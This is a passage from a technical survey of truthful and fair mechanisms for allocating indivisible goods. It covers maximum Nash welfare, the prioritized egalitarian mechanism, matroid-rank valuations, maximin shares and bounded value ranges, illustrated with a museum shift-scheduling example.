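Fairness in step 3 conflicts with truthfulness in step 4 because EFX requires the leftovers to go to one agent in step 1. EF1 does not require this, and a computer search by Halpern and colleagues found a truthful, EF1 and Pareto-optimal rule that allocates every good for two agents and six goods. It cannot be an MNW rule. With unrestricted additive valuations, no rule has all these properties even for five goods, so binary values help even when every good must be allocated. The search did not finish for seven goods, and Halpern and colleagues left the question open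 for seven or more.

### Which other rules have the same properties

MNW is not the only rule that satisfies EF1 and Pareto-optimality. Suppose agent 1 wants a, b, c and d, and agent 2 wants c, d, e, f, g and h. MNW gives each agent four goods. Giving agent 1 only a and b and agent 2 the other six is also Pareto-optimal, and it is envy-free because agent 1 wants only two of agent 2's goods. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations: Characterizations*, use this example to ask what, if anything, singles out MNW.

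They prove that, for any number of agents, a rule always chooses an MNW allocation if it is truthful, EF1, neutral, minimally complete and invariant under disapproving unassigned goods (IDU). Minimal completeness means that the rule allocates all the wanted goods and no others. IDU means that the allocation stays the same when an agent stops wanting a good she did not receive. Together, minimal completeness and IDU imply Pareto-optimality. If a wanted good went to an agent who did not want it, everyone else could stop wanting it without changing the allocation, and the rule would then violate minimal completeness by allocating an unwanted good.

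Their argument for two agents, applied to the eight goods, shows why a rule with all five properties cannot choose the division into two and six:

1. Suppose it does, and let agent 1 also want e. She cannot get c or d now, because she would then have gained by claiming e before. If she got e, she could stop wanting c and by IDU keep a, b and e. But that profile is the original one with c and e exchanged, so neutrality allows her only two goods. She therefore still gets only a and b.
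2. Let her also want f. The same argument shows that she still gets two goods.
3. She now wants six goods and has two, while agent 2 holds the other four. This violates EF1.

With more agents, the proof takes the shortest chain along which a transfer would increase the product and shows that another profile would have a shorter one.

The theorem needs all five properties. Without EF1, a rule can give agent 1 everything she wants and agent 2 whatever only agent 2 wants. For each of the other four properties, the counterexample is an MNW rule with an exception for a few small cases. The one that violates minimal completeness discards the good whenever there is only one. The one that violates IDU gives a single good to agent 2 when only agent 1 wants it. Nobody would choose these four rules over MNW. A designer who wants a real alternative would have to give up EF1 or find a more natural rule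 that violates one of the other conditions.

IDU is the least familiar condition, but picking sequences and rules that maximise some measure of welfare satisfy it if they break ties consistently. For two agents, Brandl and colleagues can replace it with the conditions that goods go only to agents who want them and that nobody loses when a good is added. In the proof, they describe a profile by three numbers, which count the goods that both agents want, that only the first wants and that only the second wants. Three agents would require seven numbers, and the argument does not readily extend to that case.

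With binary valuations, maximising the product of the values chooses the same allocations as maximising the sum of their square roots, or of any other strictly concave function of them. A transfer from an agent with x goods to one with y increases any of these measures exactly when x exceeds y + 1. The rule that maximises the smallest value, then the second smallest, and so on, also chooses the same allocations. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the product to these other measures of welfare that reward equality.

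The weighted Nash rule and rules based on harmonic sums can choose different allocations when agents have unequal entitlements. Suppose agent 1 is entitled to four times as much as agent 2 and both want the same three goods. The weighted Nash rule gives agent 2 one good, because it first makes sure that as many agents as possible get something. A rule that maximises the weighted sum of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/v, where v is an agent's number of goods, gives all three to agent 1, since 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 7.3 is more than 4 × (1 + 1/2) + 1 = 7. Suksompong and Teh (2023), in *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations*, prove that every rule that maximises a weighted sum of a concave function of agents' values is group strategyproof with suitable tie-breaking, so truthfulness gives no reason to prefer one over another. They consider the harmonic rules stronger candidates because Luisa Montanari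 and co-authors had shown that these give better guarantees against envy when entitlements differ.

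## Wanted goods that can be redundant: matroid-rank valuations

The maximum Nash welfare rule for binary additive valuations assumes that a wanted good is worth 1 to an agent whatever else she holds. The museum's ban on working twice in one day breaks this assumption. A student guide who wants the Monday morning, Monday evening and Tuesday morning shifts can work only two of them. The designer can build such a public constraint into every student's valuation by counting only the shifts she could work.

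This always produces a matroid-rank valuation. Any part of a workable schedule is workable. If one workable schedule has more shifts than another, it covers a day that the smaller one leaves free, so that day's shift can be added to the smaller one. The same argument works if the museum also allows at most four shifts a week. Babaioff and colleagues design a truthful rule for all such valuations, whether the constraints come from the museum or from the students' own lives.

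### Passing goods along when some are redundant

With binary additive valuations, an agent in the middle of a chain of transfers gives up one wanted good and receives another. When goods can be redundant, she may have to replace more than one. Suppose agent 1 wants only a, agent 3 wants b and c, and agent 4 wants only d. Agent 2 wants all four goods but can use only one of b and d. She holds a and b, agent 3 holds c, and agent 4 holds d. To give agent 1 a good so that only agent 4 loses value, agent 2 has to replace both of her goods. She gives a to agent 1, exchanges b for agent 3's c, and takes d from agent 4. She could not keep b and replace a with d, because b and d together are worth only 1 to her.

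An allocation is non-redundant if every good adds 1 to the value of its holder's bundle, so that each agent's value is the number of goods she holds. Babaioff and colleagues prove that if an agent has fewer goods in one non-redundant allocation, A, than in another, B, then A can be changed into a non-redundant allocation in which she has one more good. Either one agent who has more goods in A than in B loses a good, or there is one fewer unallocated good. Everyone else keeps the same number of goods, though perhaps not the same ones.

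### Lorenz domination

The rule compares allocations by the sums of the agents' smallest values. One allocation Lorenz-dominates another if, for every k, the sum of its k smallest values is at least as large. For example, the values 1, 1, 2 and 2 dominate the values 0, 2, 2 and 2, because their running totals are 1, 2, 4 and 6 rather than 0, 2, 4 and 6. A Lorenz-dominating allocation dominates every other allocation.

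In general, such an allocation may not exist. If agent 1 values each of two goods at 1.1 and agent 2 values each at 1, giving both goods to agent 1 yields a total of 2.2 but leaves agent 2 with 0. Giving each agent one good raises the minimum to 1 but lowers the total to 2.1.

For matroid-rank valuations, a Lorenz-dominating allocation always exists. Let W(S) be the largest total value that a group S of agents could reach if nobody outside the group received anything. Suppose the agents are served one at a time, each receiving as many useful goods as possible without lowering the value of anyone served before her. By the transfer result, the agents served so far always have the largest total they could have. If the members of S are served first, then agent u, then agent v, the members of S end up with a total of W(S), and v gets W(S ∪ {u, v}) − W(S ∪ {u}). Together these cannot exceed W(S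 ∪ {v}), so W(S ∪ {u}) + W(S ∪ {v}) ≥ W(S) + W(S ∪ {u, v}). An agent therefore adds no more to a group's total than to the total of any smaller group within it. Bhaskar Dutta and Debraj Ray proved in 1989 that a Lorenz-dominating allocation exists whenever this condition holds.

### The prioritized egalitarian mechanism

The rule has four steps:

1. Ask every agent for her valuation. If a report is not a matroid-rank valuation, treat that agent as wanting nothing.
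2. Consider only the non-redundant allocations.
3. Among these, keep the Lorenz-dominating ones.
4. If several remain, choose one that is best for agent 1, then for agent 2, and so on, in an order that does not depend on the reports.

The priority order works as if each agent i also owned a private token worth i/n² to her. The tokens are together worth less than 1, so they can only break ties. A higher-priority agent has a less valuable token, which makes her slightly poorer, so a rule that favours the poorest agents favours her. With the tokens included, each agent gets the same value in every Lorenz-dominating allocation.

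An instance from the same paper has six shifts and four students:

| Student | Shifts she can work | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, e, f | Only one of e and f |
| 2 | a, b | None |
| 3 | c, e, f | None |
| 4 | a, d, e, f | None |

The most even way to distribute six shifts among four students is 2, 2, 1 and 1, and this is possible here. The priority order decides who gets two:

| Priority order | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 |
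|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | a, e | b | c, f | d |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | e | a, b | c | d, f |

In the first row, student 1 can have two shifts only if one of them is a, which leaves student 2 with b. If student 2 hid that she can work b, the rule would have to give her a, since she would otherwise have nothing, but she would still have only one shift. The lie would help her if she liked a slightly better than b, so such near-equal values require a different mechanism.

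As in the binary additive case, the rule allocates only useful goods, so student 4 gains nothing by hiding that she can work d. For the same reason, the rule still works if unwanted shifts are a burden.

### Why honesty is the best policy

Suppose an agent lies and receives a bundle L. Let U be a largest subset of L that she can truly use, so that L is worth |U| to her. The truthfulness proof changes her report from the lie to the truth in four steps:

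1. She keeps the lie but drops all goods outside L. She still receives L, because the change only removes allocations that the rule might have chosen, and the one it did choose is still available.
2. She also drops all goods outside U, and she receives exactly U.
3. Within U, every good adds 1 under both the lie and the truth. So the report is now her true valuation restricted to U.
4. She adds back the other goods, one at a time, until she reports her full true valuation. The number of goods she receives never falls, so she ends with at least |U| useful goods.

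Step 4 relies on the transfer result. Suppose that adding a good g to the report lowered the agent's number of goods. Let A be the allocation before the change and B the one after it. Let q be the agent with the fewest goods in B among those who lost goods, and let r be the agent with the fewest goods in A among those who gained, with ties going to higher priority. If r's number in A is below q's number in B, a transfer to r would improve A. If it is above, a transfer to q would improve B. If the numbers are equal, the priority order decides which of the two transfers is an improvement. The transfer to r never gives g to the agent who is changing her report, so it is also possible under her old report. Either improvement is therefore a contradiction, because the rule had already chosen the best allocation for each report. A similar comparison proves step 2.

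### What the rule guarantees, before and after the draw

The last running total is the sum of all values, so a Lorenz-dominating allocation maximises total value. In the museum, the rule therefore fills as many shifts as possible. The allocation also maximises Nash welfare, and it has the smallest variance of values among all allocations with the largest total value.

EFX follows from the matroid property. Suppose agent 1 envied agent 2, who held at least two more goods. Then some good in agent 2's bundle would add 1 to the value of agent 1's. Since both bundles are non-redundant, moving that good would make the values more even, which is impossible. An envied agent therefore has at most one more good than the envious one, as in the binary additive case.

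As with binary additive valuations, if the priority order is drawn at random, every outcome still has all these properties, and reporting truthfully is still optimal even for an agent who knows the draw. Babaioff and colleagues also prove that the lottery is stochastically envy-free. For every number t, an agent is at least as likely to receive a bundle she values at t or more as any other agent is to receive such a bundle. Each agent therefore likes her own lottery at least as much as any other agent's, whether she seeks or avoids risk.

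Ordinary ex-ante envy-freeness is weaker. Suppose agent 1 wants a, b and c, and agents 2 and 3 want those three as well as d and e. Agent 1 gets a, and a coin toss decides which of the others gets {b, c} and which gets {d, e}. Agent 2's bundle is worth 1 to agent 1 on average, the same as her own, so she has no envy ex ante. But half the time it is worth 2 to her, while her own is always worth 1.

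The proof pairs each priority order with the one in which two agents swap places. The agent who might envy the other under the original order gets at least as many goods under the swapped order as the other had under the original. The proof must also account for changes in what other agents get. In the museum instance, when students 1 and 4 swap places, student 2 gains a shift and student 3 loses one.

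### Coalitions and a test for truthful rules

Barman and Verma (2021), in *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations*, extend truthfulness to groups by showing that no coalition can lie so that all its members gain. Suppose one could. Let h be the liar who gets the fewest goods after the lie, with ties going to higher priority. The proof finds a chain of goods between h and an honest agent ℓ who lost goods through the lie. The chain can carry a good from ℓ to h in the honest allocation and from a liar back to ℓ in the allocation after the lie. In the simplest case that liar is h herself:

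- In the honest allocation, ℓ has at most one good more than h, because otherwise a transfer to h would have been an improvement.
- After the lie, h has gained, ℓ has lost, and h has at most one good more than ℓ for the same reason.
- Both can hold only if ℓ started with exactly one good more than h and h ends with exactly one more than ℓ.
- The tie-break would then have to favour ℓ over h in the honest allocation and h over ℓ after the lie, which is impossible with a fixed priority order.

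Even with lotteries, no mechanism whose outcomes are always EF1 and Pareto-optimal can prevent a coalition from misreporting to help one member without hurting the others. For example, suppose agent 1 wants a and b, agent 2 wants c and d, and agent 3 can use any one of the four. Agent 3 must get exactly one good, which agent 1 or agent 2 also wants. If that good is sometimes a, she can claim that only c and d are of use to her. She still gets one good, and agent 1 now always gets both a and b.

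Barman and Verma also characterize all deterministic truthful rules for matroid-rank valuations. Any truthful rule can take redundant goods away from their holders without changing anybody's value, so it is enough to consider non-redundant rules. Such a rule is truthful exactly when, for every agent and all reports of the others:

- dropping one good from her report leaves the number of goods she receives unchanged or lowers it by one;
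- dropping any set of goods that she did not receive leaves this number unchanged.

If dropping a good from her list could raise the number of goods an agent receives, she could gain by hiding that she wants it. If dropping a good g could lower the number by two or more, an agent who had no use for g could gain by claiming to want it, since at most one of the goods she then received would be worthless to her. The converse follows the same steps as the proof above. These conditions are simple to check because they concern only how many goods an agent gets. For instance, the rule that served agents who ask for only one good before everyone else fails the first condition, because an agent who wanted two goods and got none could get one by dropping the other from her list.

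### The maximin share

With binary additive valuations, the prioritized egalitarian mechanism gives every agent her maximin share. This guarantee fails for matroid-rank valuations. Suppose two agents divide six shifts, with a and b on Monday and the other four at the weekend. Agent 1 wants only a and b and can work both. Agent 2 can work one of a and b and any two of the weekend shifts, so she can use at most three. Her maximin share is 3, because she can put one Monday shift and two weekend shifts in each pile. But the mechanism gives each agent two shifts, which leaves agent 2 one short of her share. It chooses this allocation because the values 2 and 2 Lorenz-dominate 1 and 3.

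Babaioff and colleagues prove that an agent always gets at least half of her maximin share. Suppose instead that she has x goods and her share is more than 2x. Each of the n piles in her best division then contains at least x + 1 goods that would each add 1 to the value of her bundle, so there are at least n(x + 1) such goods. Each of the other n − 1 agents holds at most x + 1 of them, since the rule would otherwise have moved one to her. At least x + 1 are therefore left over, and giving her one would raise the total value, which the rule already maximises. The bound is nearly tight when there are many agents, because in one family of instances an agent whose share is 2n − 1 gets only n goods.

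Barman and Verma showed in earlier work that, for matroid-rank valuations, some Pareto-optimal allocation always gives every agent her full maximin share, so the loss is not due to a conflict between the maximin share and efficiency. Their later paper on truthful mechanisms proves that no deterministic, truthful and index-oblivious rule can always find such an allocation. A rule is index-oblivious if renaming the goods does not change the value any agent receives. This is slightly weaker than neutrality, which requires the bundles themselves to change only by the renaming.

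The proof uses the six shifts and two agents above, and assumes that such a rule exists:

1. Agent 1 must get one of a and b, since her share is 1, and agent 2 must get three useful shifts. Say agent 1 gets a, and agent 2 gets b and two weekend shifts, c and d.
2. Let agent 2 now want exactly b, c and d. She has only dropped goods that she did not receive, so she still gets three. Agent 1, who wants a and b, gets only a.
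3. Exchange the names of b and c. Agent 1 now wants a and c, agent 2 still wants b, c and d, and the values must stay at 1 and 3. Agent 1 again gets only a. The same holds if she wants a and d.
4. Let agent 1 want a, b, c and d. Her maximin share is now 2. Nobody else wants a, so she gets a and at least one of b, c and d. Call that one y.
5. An agent 1 who wants only a and y gets just a if she is honest. By asking for all four she gets both, so the rule is not truthful.

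All valuations are binary additive from step 2 onwards. The maximum Nash welfare rule avoids the contradiction because in step 2 it gives agent 1 both a and b and gives agent 2 the other two. In step 1, the limit on how many shifts agent 2 can use forces the split into one and three, and truthfulness then carries that split over to binary additive valuations.

The theorem still holds if Pareto-optimality is weakened to the condition that no unallocated good would add value to anyone's bundle. It does not cover lotteries, rules that withhold useful goods, or rules that treat goods differently according to their names.

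### Fast computation and unequal entitlements

The mechanism runs in polynomial time if the reports have a compact form, such as a list of rules about days and weeks, that lets a computer quickly find the value of any bundle. Babaioff and colleagues' algorithm first finds a non-redundant allocation with the largest total value by solving a matroid intersection problem, a standard task in combinatorial optimisation. It then repeatedly looks for a pair of agents between whom a transfer would make the allocation more even or improve the tie-break. Each check requires solving another matroid intersection problem, and the number of improvements is at most proportional to m²n².

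Vignesh Viswanathan and Yair Zick found a simpler method called Yankee Swap, after the party game in which guests may steal one another's presents. The agent with the fewest goods moves next, with ties going to higher priority. She takes an unallocated good that is useful to her or takes one from another agent, who must replace it at once in the same way. The chain has to end with an unallocated good, and an agent who can start no such chain drops out. On the six shifts of the first museum instance, it can run as follows:

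| Move | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each student takes a free shift | e | a | c | f |
| Student 1 takes a, and student 2 replaces it with b | a, e | b | c | f |
| Student 2 can start no chain and drops out | a, e | b | c | f |
| Student 3 takes f, and student 4 replaces it with d | a, e | b | c, f | d |

The prioritized egalitarian mechanism chose this same allocation. Shah and Verma (2026), in *Fair Division Under Boolean Valuations*, credit Viswanathan and Zick with truthful mechanisms of this kind for a wide range of fairness objectives.

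Unequal entitlements call for other objectives, because someone entitled to twice as much should not end up level with everyone else. Suksompong and Teh (2023) proved that weighted rules can still be truthful for all matroid-rank valuations, and that this holds for coalitions as well as individual agents.

### Where truthfulness and maximum total value separate

The next larger class in the usual hierarchy is XOS valuations, each of which is the maximum of several additive valuations. When every extra good adds 0 or 1, an XOS valuation can be described by a list of sets, and a bundle is worth the largest number of goods it shares with any one of them. For the student who can work either one long shift a or any or all of the short shifts b, c and d, these sets are {a} and {b, c, d}.

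Babaioff and colleagues use this valuation to show that even a lottery cannot be truthful in expectation if every outcome must maximise total value. Suppose that both students can work only the short shifts b, c and d. The rule has to hand out all three, so one student, say student 1, expects at least 1.5 of them. Now suppose that student 1 can also work the long shift a, but not together with any short shift. The only way to reach the maximum total of 4 is to give her a and the other student all three short shifts. She therefore gets 1 if she is honest, but expects at least 1.5 if she hides the long shift. The same example rules out a truthful lottery that always maximises Nash welfare.

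This argument requires that agents can be partly satisfied. Shah and Verma study valuations that assign every bundle a value of 0 or 1 and need not be submodular or even monotone. One rule satisfies as many agents as possible, then uses as few goods as possible to do so, and breaks ties in a fixed way. If all agents value the empty bundle at 0, this rule is Pareto-optimal and meets a version of EFX, and no coalition can lie so that all its members gain.

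For XOS valuations with marginal values of 0 and 1, no deterministic truthful rule for two agents can guarantee more than √3 − 1, or about 73 percent, of the largest total value. Suppose both agents can use only the goods in a large set A, and the rule guarantees a fraction c of the largest total. One of them then gets at least c|A|/2 goods from A. Now suppose she can instead use a separate set B, slightly smaller than the bundle she got, but cannot combine it with A. Because the rule is truthful, reporting B must give her at least as much value as hiding it, so her value has to come from A. Both agents then share A, and the total is at most |A|, although |A| + |B| was possible. The fraction c is therefore at most about 1/(1 + c/2), which gives c ≤ √3 − 1.

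Fairness and total value also conflict for these valuations, even when everybody is honest. Suppose agent 1 can use any of 22 goods, and agent 2 can use any of those 22 or any of another 10, but not both kinds together. The largest total is 32, with agent 1 getting the 22 and agent 2 the 10. This violates EF1 because agent 2 values her own bundle at 10 and agent 1's at 22. If agent 2 gets her value from the 10 goods, EF1 limits agent 1 to 11 of the 22, so the total is at most 21. If both agents share the 22 goods, the total is at most 22. In similar instances with n agents, every EF1 allocation loses nearly half of the largest total as n grows.

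## Values confined to a bounded range

The mechanisms for binary and matroid-rank valuations rely on agents liking all useful goods equally. With unrestricted additive values, an agent may like one good a thousand times as much as another. Several assumptions fall between these extremes. One is that every good is worth between 1 and r to every agent. Another allows unwanted goods worth 0 but requires every wanted good to be worth between 1 and 1 + ε. The loosest requires only that no good be worth more than a fraction α of an agent's total value for all the goods.

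### Every good worth between 1 and r

Only the ratio r of an agent's highest value to her lowest matters. If her values for the goods range from 20 to 25 dollars, r is 1.25.

Additive values are leveled when r is close enough to 1. Goods that two bundles share don't affect which one an agent prefers, so they can be removed from both. If the smaller bundle then has j goods, the larger has at least j + 1. In the worst case the j goods are worth r each and the j + 1 goods are worth 1 each, so the agent is certain to prefer the larger bundle when r is below (j + 1)/j. This bound is lowest for the largest possible j. Bundles of j and j + 1 goods with none in common need 2j + 1 goods, so with m goods the largest j is k = ⌊(m − 1)/2⌋, and values are certain to be leveled when r is below (k + 1)/k. With nine goods the threshold is 1.25, since five goods worth 1 each and four goods worth 1.25 each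 have the same total value. With a hundred goods it is about 1.02.

Below the threshold, the nearly equal quotas of Christodoulou and Christoforidis are truthful and satisfy EFX. Equal quotas remain fair somewhat beyond it. Suppose there are m = nk goods and each agent takes k, which are worth at least k to her. If she removes any one good from another agent's bundle, the remaining k − 1 goods are worth at most (k − 1)r to her. The allocation therefore satisfies EFX whenever r is at most k/(k − 1). With three agents and nine goods, for example, r can be as high as 1.5. This bound depends on the number of goods per agent, whereas the bound for leveled values depends on the total number of goods.

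Equal quotas of k goods guarantee each agent at least 1/r of her maximin share, for any r. Every division into n bundles has a bundle with at most k goods, so her share is at most kr, while the k goods she receives are worth at least k. The bound improves because the maximin share never exceeds 1/n of her value for all the goods. The other agents hold (n − 1)k goods worth at most r each to her, so she gets at least n/(1 + (n − 1)r) of her share. For three agents and r = 1.5, that is three quarters instead of two thirds.

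EF1 fails as soon as r exceeds k/(k − 1). Suppose two agents share eight goods, and both value four of them at 1.5 and the others at 1. The threshold is 4/3. Agent 1 takes the four better goods, and agent 2 gets the other four, which are worth 4 to her. Even after one good is removed from agent 1's bundle, agent 2 values the rest at 4.5.

Another deterministic truthful rule does better. It splits the eight goods in advance into two parts of four. Agent 1 takes two goods from one part, agent 2 takes two from the other, and each gets what the other leaves. This is one of the picking mechanisms that Amanatidis and colleagues characterized, so it is truthful. Agent 1 values the pair she chose at least as much as the pair she left. Her two goods from the other part are worth at least 2 in total, and removing one of agent 2's two goods from that part leaves one good worth at most r. The same argument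 applies to agent 2, so EF1 holds for r up to 2.

The idea extends to any number of agents. They choose in one order in the first part and in the reverse order in the second, each taking half of her goods in each part. An agent then chooses after any given rival in only one part, which raises the EF1 threshold to k/(k − 2) for even k. If k is odd, the parts are slightly unequal and the threshold is (k + 1)/(k − 1).

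| Agents and goods | Values are leveled for r below | Equal quotas satisfy EF1 for r up to | Two parts with reversed order satisfy EF1 for r up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 3 and 9 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 and 30 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 10 and 100 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

The rule splits the goods into parts according to their names, so it is not neutral. Its threshold falls towards 1 as the number of goods per agent grows. The two-agent characterization does not cover narrow ranges, so it does not settle whether another deterministic truthful rule could do better.

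Lotteries are less sensitive to the range. With two agents, Bu and Tao's coin toss satisfies EF1 for any additive values. *Truthful Fair Division* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2010) gives a lottery for any number of agents when every value is a whole number from 1 to M. It sorts the goods into bins so that each agent reports the same value for all the goods in a bin, then splits each bin at random into n equal parts, one for each agent, and gives every leftover good to a random agent.

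As with the coin toss, an agent expects exactly her proportional share whatever she reports, but reporting honestly limits how far she can fall below it. There are at most Mⁿ bins, and each has at most n − 1 leftover goods worth at most M each, so an honest agent falls short of her proportional share by less than Mⁿ⁺¹. Since that share is at least m/n, the shortfall is at most a fraction nMⁿ⁺¹/m of it in any outcome. With values from 1 to 3, keeping this fraction below a tenth takes 540 goods for two agents and 36,450 for five.

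Mossel and Tamuz also raise agents' expected value with a second lottery. It draws a complete division at random and keeps it if every agent reports that her bundle is worth more than her proportional share. Otherwise it uses the bins as a fallback. An agent can only approve or block the proposed division, and if she is honest she approves exactly the bundles worth more to her than the expected value of the fallback. If some division gives everyone more than the proportional share, honest agents therefore expect more than that share.

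### Wanted goods worth almost the same

A valuation is ε-dichotomous if it is submodular and each extra good adds either 0 or between 1 and 1 + ε. Babaioff and colleagues use this class to test how much their results for matroid-rank valuations depend on exact indifference. They call the additive case ε-leveled. In that case, if ε is below 1/m, rounding a bundle's value down to a whole number gives the number of wanted goods in it. The designer can therefore ask each agent which goods she wants and run the prioritized egalitarian mechanism on the lists. If everyone is honest, the guarantees on total value, envy and the maximin share hold up to a factor of 1 + ε.

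But an agent can now gain by lying, because she can influence which goods she gets, though she cannot get more of them. Suppose two agents want both H and L, and each values H at 1 + ε and L at 1. The mechanism gives each of them one good. The agent who would get L can claim to want only H, and the mechanism must then give her H and the other agent L. A lie raises an agent's value by a factor of at most 1 + ε, but lying can reduce the total value by a much larger factor. If both agents claim to want only H, the mechanism discards L, and the total value drops from 2 + ε to 1 + ε.

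No truthful rule, with or without a lottery, can always maximize total value. Such a rule would have to give each good to whoever reports the highest value for it, so an agent who values a good at 1 would report 1 + ε. Giving every wanted good to someone who wants it still achieves at least 1/(1 + ε) of the maximum. One truthful way to do this is to let each agent in turn take everything she wants, but the first agent may then take everything.

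Even a weak fairness condition is too much for a deterministic rule. Babaioff and colleagues prove that with two agents and three goods, no deterministic truthful rule can give every wanted good to someone who wants it and also give at least one good to any agent who wants two. Assume that such a rule exists:

1. Consider three profiles, in which both agents want only a, only b or only c. Somebody gets the good each time, so one agent gets it in at least two of the profiles. Say agent 1 gets a when both want only a, and b when both want only b.
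2. Let agent 1 want a and b and like a slightly better, while agent 2 wants only a. Agent 1 must get b, because nobody else wants it. She must also get a, because she could have secured a by asking for nothing else, and a is worth more to her than b.
3. If agent 1 likes b slightly better and agent 2 wants only b, agent 1 gets both goods for the same reason. She must then also get both when she likes a better and agent 2 wants only b, since she could otherwise lie about which one she prefers.
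4. Let agent 2 now want both a and b, while agent 1 still likes a better. If agent 2 got a, she would have had a reason to lie in step 2, and if she got b, in step 3. She therefore gets neither, although she wants two goods.

If agent 1 valued a and b equally, b alone would satisfy her in step 2, and the argument would go no further. The maximum Nash welfare rule meets both requirements when each agent values all the goods she wants equally, but this positive result fails once those values can differ, even by an arbitrarily small amount.

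A truthful lottery also cannot satisfy EFX in every outcome and still give every wanted good to someone who wants it. In the example with H and L, EFX gives each agent one good, so at least one agent sometimes gets L. If she claims to want only H, the two requirements together force the rule to give her H every time. EF1 would let the rule sometimes give both goods to the other agent and leave the liar with nothing, since her reported envy disappears when H is removed.

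The mechanism of Babaioff and colleagues uses this freedom by holding out one or two goods at random:

1. Each agent lists the goods she wants.
2. The mechanism draws one good at random and sets it aside. With probability 1 − 1/m, it also sets aside a second one.
3. It draws a random priority order and runs the prioritized egalitarian mechanism on the remaining goods.
4. It reverses the order for the goods set aside. The first of them goes to the first agent in the reversed order who wants it, and she then moves to the end of the line. The second good, if there is one, goes to the first agent in the new line who wants it.

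Both stages are truthful for agents who only count wanted goods, so for every draw an honest list brings an agent as many wanted goods as any lie would. A lie can therefore only improve the quality of her goods, and this gain is at most ε per good, or εm in total. Against this, she risks losing a whole good worth at least 1. Two kinds of lie are possible:

- She hides a good that she wants. With probability 1/m the mechanism sets aside only one good, with probability 1/m it is the hidden one, and with probability 1/n she is first in line for it. She then gets nothing from this stage, whereas honesty would have brought her the good.
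- She claims an unwanted good x. Let y be a good that both she and some other agent want. The mechanism sets aside x first and y second with probability (1 − 1/m) × 1/(m(m − 1)) = 1/m², and she is first in line with probability 1/n. She receives x, moves to the end, and loses y to the other agent.

Either lie makes her lose a good she wants with probability at least 1/(nm²). This loss outweighs the possible gain if εm < 1/(nm²), that is, if ε < 1/(nm³). If nobody else wants any of the goods she wants, she gets all of them by being honest and cannot gain by lying.

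When two agents both want H and L, an honest agent always gets one of them, each with probability 1/2, so her expected value is 1 + ε/2. If she claims to want only H, she gets it with probability 5/8. She is certain to get it only if the mechanism sets aside L first and H second, because the other agent then takes L and moves behind her. In the other three of the four equally likely cases, her chance is 1/2. Lying therefore gives her an expected value of 5/8 × (1 + ε), which is far less than 1 + ε/2 for small ε.

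In this example the lie would be unprofitable for any ε below 3, although the theorem's sufficient condition is ε below 1/16. For three agents and nine goods, the bound falls to 1/2187. If the least valuable good an agent wants is worth 100 dollars to them, the best one may then be worth at most about 4.6 cents more. The method therefore suits agents who are very nearly indifferent among the goods they want, and they must be closer to indifferent when there are more goods.

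In return, if everyone is honest, every outcome gives each wanted good to an agent who wants it. Each agent gets at least 1/(1 + ε) of her maximin share, and EF1 holds up to the same factor. The reversed order makes EF1 possible. In the main stage, an agent never envies anyone with lower priority and envies those with higher priority by at most one good. The other stage reverses these roles, so overall no agent falls more than one good behind another. Some loss on the maximin share is unavoidable, because David Kurokawa and co-authors found instances with ε-leveled valuations in which not everyone can get her full share.

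Each honest agent also gets at least her proportional share in expectation. An agent who learned the draw in advance could gain by lying, but by a factor of at most 1 + ε. The mechanism runs in polynomial time.

The method does not extend to all submodular ε-dichotomous valuations. Suppose each of two students can work only one shift, and both slightly prefer shift H to shift L. When both are honest, at least one of them, say student 1, is not certain to get H. If she claims that she can work only H, a truthful rule must still sometimes deny it to her, or she would gain by lying. Whenever she is denied H, student 2 can fill only one shift, so the total value is at most 1 + ε when 2 + ε was possible. For small ε this is barely more than half, so no truthful rule, even one that uses a lottery, can guarantee a fixed fraction above one half of the best total for all ε. With additive values, student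 2 could have used both shifts.

### A cap on the value of a single good

Suppose each agent's values for the m goods add up to 1 and her best good is worth α. If all values lie between 1 and r before this rescaling, α is at most r/(m − 1 + r), so a narrow range implies a low cap on the value of any single good. The range can still be wide under a low cap, because an agent's value can be concentrated in a small part of the goods. If agent 2 values ten goods out of a hundred at almost 0.1 each and the rest at almost nothing, agent 1 can take all ten with a quota of 50 goods.

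The cap limits how unequal an agent's own best division can be. In 1987, Theodore Hill derived a lower bound Vₙ(α) on the maximin share, as a function of α and the number of agents n, and proved that agents with the same α can all get at least this much at once. Markakis and Psomas (2011), in *On Worst-Case Allocations in the Presence of Indivisible Goods*, extended the result to agents whose best goods differ in value. Each agent i can get at least Vₙ(αᵢ), where αᵢ is the value of her best good, and an algorithm finds such an allocation in polynomial time. This guarantee is weaker than the maximin share, but it can always be met, and for a given number of agents it can be computed from αᵢ alone.

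For two agents, V₂(α) is 1 − α when α is at least 2/3, and 1/3 when α is between 1/3 and 2/3. Below that it rises in steps towards 1/2. Li, Moulin and colleagues (2023), in *On Hill's Worst-Case Guarantee for Indivisible Bads*, worked out the exact smallest maximin share for two agents:

| Value of the best good (α) | Hill's guarantee V₂(α) | Smallest possible maximin share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4375 |
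| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The exact value can rise with α. An agent whose best good is worth exactly 0.5 has a maximin share of 0.5, because she can put that good in one pile and everything else in the other. Hill's function never rises with α, so it matches the share that can be guaranteed when α is only an upper limit. An agent whose best good is worth at most 0.5 might have three goods worth 1/3 each, which would make her maximin share 1/3.

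Deterministic truthful rules achieve only a small fraction of this guarantee when there are many goods. Markakis and Psomas proposed the favourite-good rule, which gives agent 1 only her favourite good. Agent 2 always reaches her guarantee. Agent 1 reaches hers if her favourite good is worth at least 1/3, but may fall far short if she values every good little. With nine goods of equal value, she gets 1/9, a quarter of the guaranteed 4/9.

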